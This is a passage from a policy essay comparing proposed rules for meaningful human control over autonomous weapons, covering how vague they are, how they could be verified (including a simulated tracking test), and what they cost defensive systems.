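The rules give different results in Case B because they disagree about when a person must exercise control. France, Horowitz and Scharre, and the advocates of human command accept a good decision before launch as sufficient. Article 36 and Amoroso and Tamburrini want a decision about something closer to the target itself. The Red Cross accepts limits set in advance but also wants a supervisor. Because it refers to a "combination" of limits, a government could argue that very tight limits make up for the lack of a radio link.

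A rule about control has its clearest advantage in case C, because it can cover an ordinary bomb dropped on a bad recommendation. But not every such rule does. The Red Cross rules apply only when no person chooses the specific target, so they don't cover a strike if someone selected the target with a hasty click.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale can also give strange results. A program that shows an officer five buildings to choose from is at level 2, which is within the default, while one that shows a single building for the officer to approve is at level 3, which needs an exception. An army could move the second program to level 2 by adding four buildings that no reasonable officer would choose.

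### Too vague to apply?

Critics of "meaningful" control usually complain that nobody knows how much is enough. Modern War Institute notes that experts have not agreed on the threshold or on the steps that would meet it. The more specific wording used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the same problem. When the ICRC published its position, Scharre predicted in Defense One (2021) that if its ideas caught on, debate would move to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable". He was right to expect this, because the ICRC itself regards every autonomous weapon as unpredictable to some degree.

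The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was partly deliberate. Lundgren and Wood quote Heather Roff, an early contributor to the idea, who called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. The law often uses vague standards, such as the reasonable care required of drivers and the feasible precautions required of attackers. But courts have heard so many driving cases that everyone has a fair idea of what reasonable care involves. Hardly any decisions to launch a weapon reach a court, and armies keep most of the evidence secret, so a vague rule about control would probably stay vague for decades.

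The remedy is to add checkable requirements to the human control standard, such as limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. It is harder to check whether an operator has "adequate information", and harder still to check whether the operator has "understanding".

A fairly simple experiment could measure tracking, even though it looks like the least measurable idea of all. Engineers could build 200 pairs of simulated scenes. In the first scene of each pair, a tank is a lawful target. The second is identical except for one fact that ought to stop the attack, such as the crew having raised its hands or a bus having pulled up alongside. The weapon scores a point for each pair in which it both attacks in the first scene and holds its fire in the second. A munition that recognizes only the shape of a tank would score close to zero. An officer who approves software's proposals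 could take the same test, using only the screens available in a real operation. If the officer scored 150 and the munition 10, the difference would reveal a good deal about control. If the officer also scored 10, the human approval would be worth very little, whatever the formal procedure.

Engineers can tune a weapon to pass a known test, and simulated valleys are simpler than real ones. A foreign inspector probably would not see the test results either. A rule about control is therefore no easier to verify in another country than France's distinction between full and partial autonomy. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to share information and accept verification, but they do not explain how to inspect code that changes every few weeks.

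### Would strict rules disarm the defender?

Rules requiring human control could hamper defensive weapons, though less often than military critics suggest. A requirement to approve every shot would leave a ship almost helpless against a salvo of missiles, but nearly all the proposals avoid this by accepting supervision instead. Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, is harder to fit under such rules because it also defends against aircraft, which usually have a pilot. Amoroso and Tamburrini waive approval of each shot only for weapons used exclusively against objects, so the crew would have to approve shots at crewed aircraft but not at missiles, and in the first seconds it may not know which it is facing. The Red Cross avoids this problem by counting aircraft as objects, but that gives pilots less protection.

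The ban on targeting people would hamper a defender only slightly, because people move slowly. An attacker running at five metres a second needs 100 seconds to cross 500 metres, which gives a guard time to look at a screen and decide whether to fire. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a robotic gun for the border with the North, can reportedly fire by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini might allow it there if a person approved each attack. A mass assault at night would make it harder to approve each attack, but a fixed gun can be connected to its operator by cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

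Mobile weapons are more difficult because they depend on radio. A rule that someone must be able to stop the weapon until the end would rule out case B for an army that has lost its radio links. That army could still use drones that home in on a target the pilot marked before losing the picture, but it would lose the ability to hunt undiscovered vehicles far behind the front. This is a real loss for a country fighting an invasion, and the strict rules would impose it to protect civilians whom a commander can no longer see.

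### Are the French conditions already a rule about control?

France's conditions for partial autonomy are, to a large extent, already a rule about human control. They cover the commander's assessment, the mission framework, safeguards and training, and are very close to Horowitz and Scharre's three components of meaningful human control, with more detail on engineering. France has in effect banned self-modifying weapons and applied a lenient rule about human control to the rest.

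The ban would fit easily into most of the other rules. The ICRC gives machine learning that changes a weapon's targeting parameters over time as an example of what makes a weapon's effects unpredictable, so the ICRC's first ban would cover a munition that retrains itself in flight. A munition that predictably widens its search might fall outside that ban, but it would break the limits on area. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, neither munition could fly without a person choosing its targets.

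The stricter rules fit less easily into French doctrine. France has no general requirement that civilians be absent, no rule against targeting people and no maximum size for the mission framework. It also does not require anyone to know anything about the particular object the weapon will hit.

France could fill most of these gaps by itself, without a treaty, a new definition of autonomy or Russia's consent. Its defence ministry could set a maximum area and duration for munitions that nobody can recall, restrict them to places where commanders have good reason to expect no civilians, and rule out people as targets. It could apply the same test of judgment to officers who approve proposals from software.
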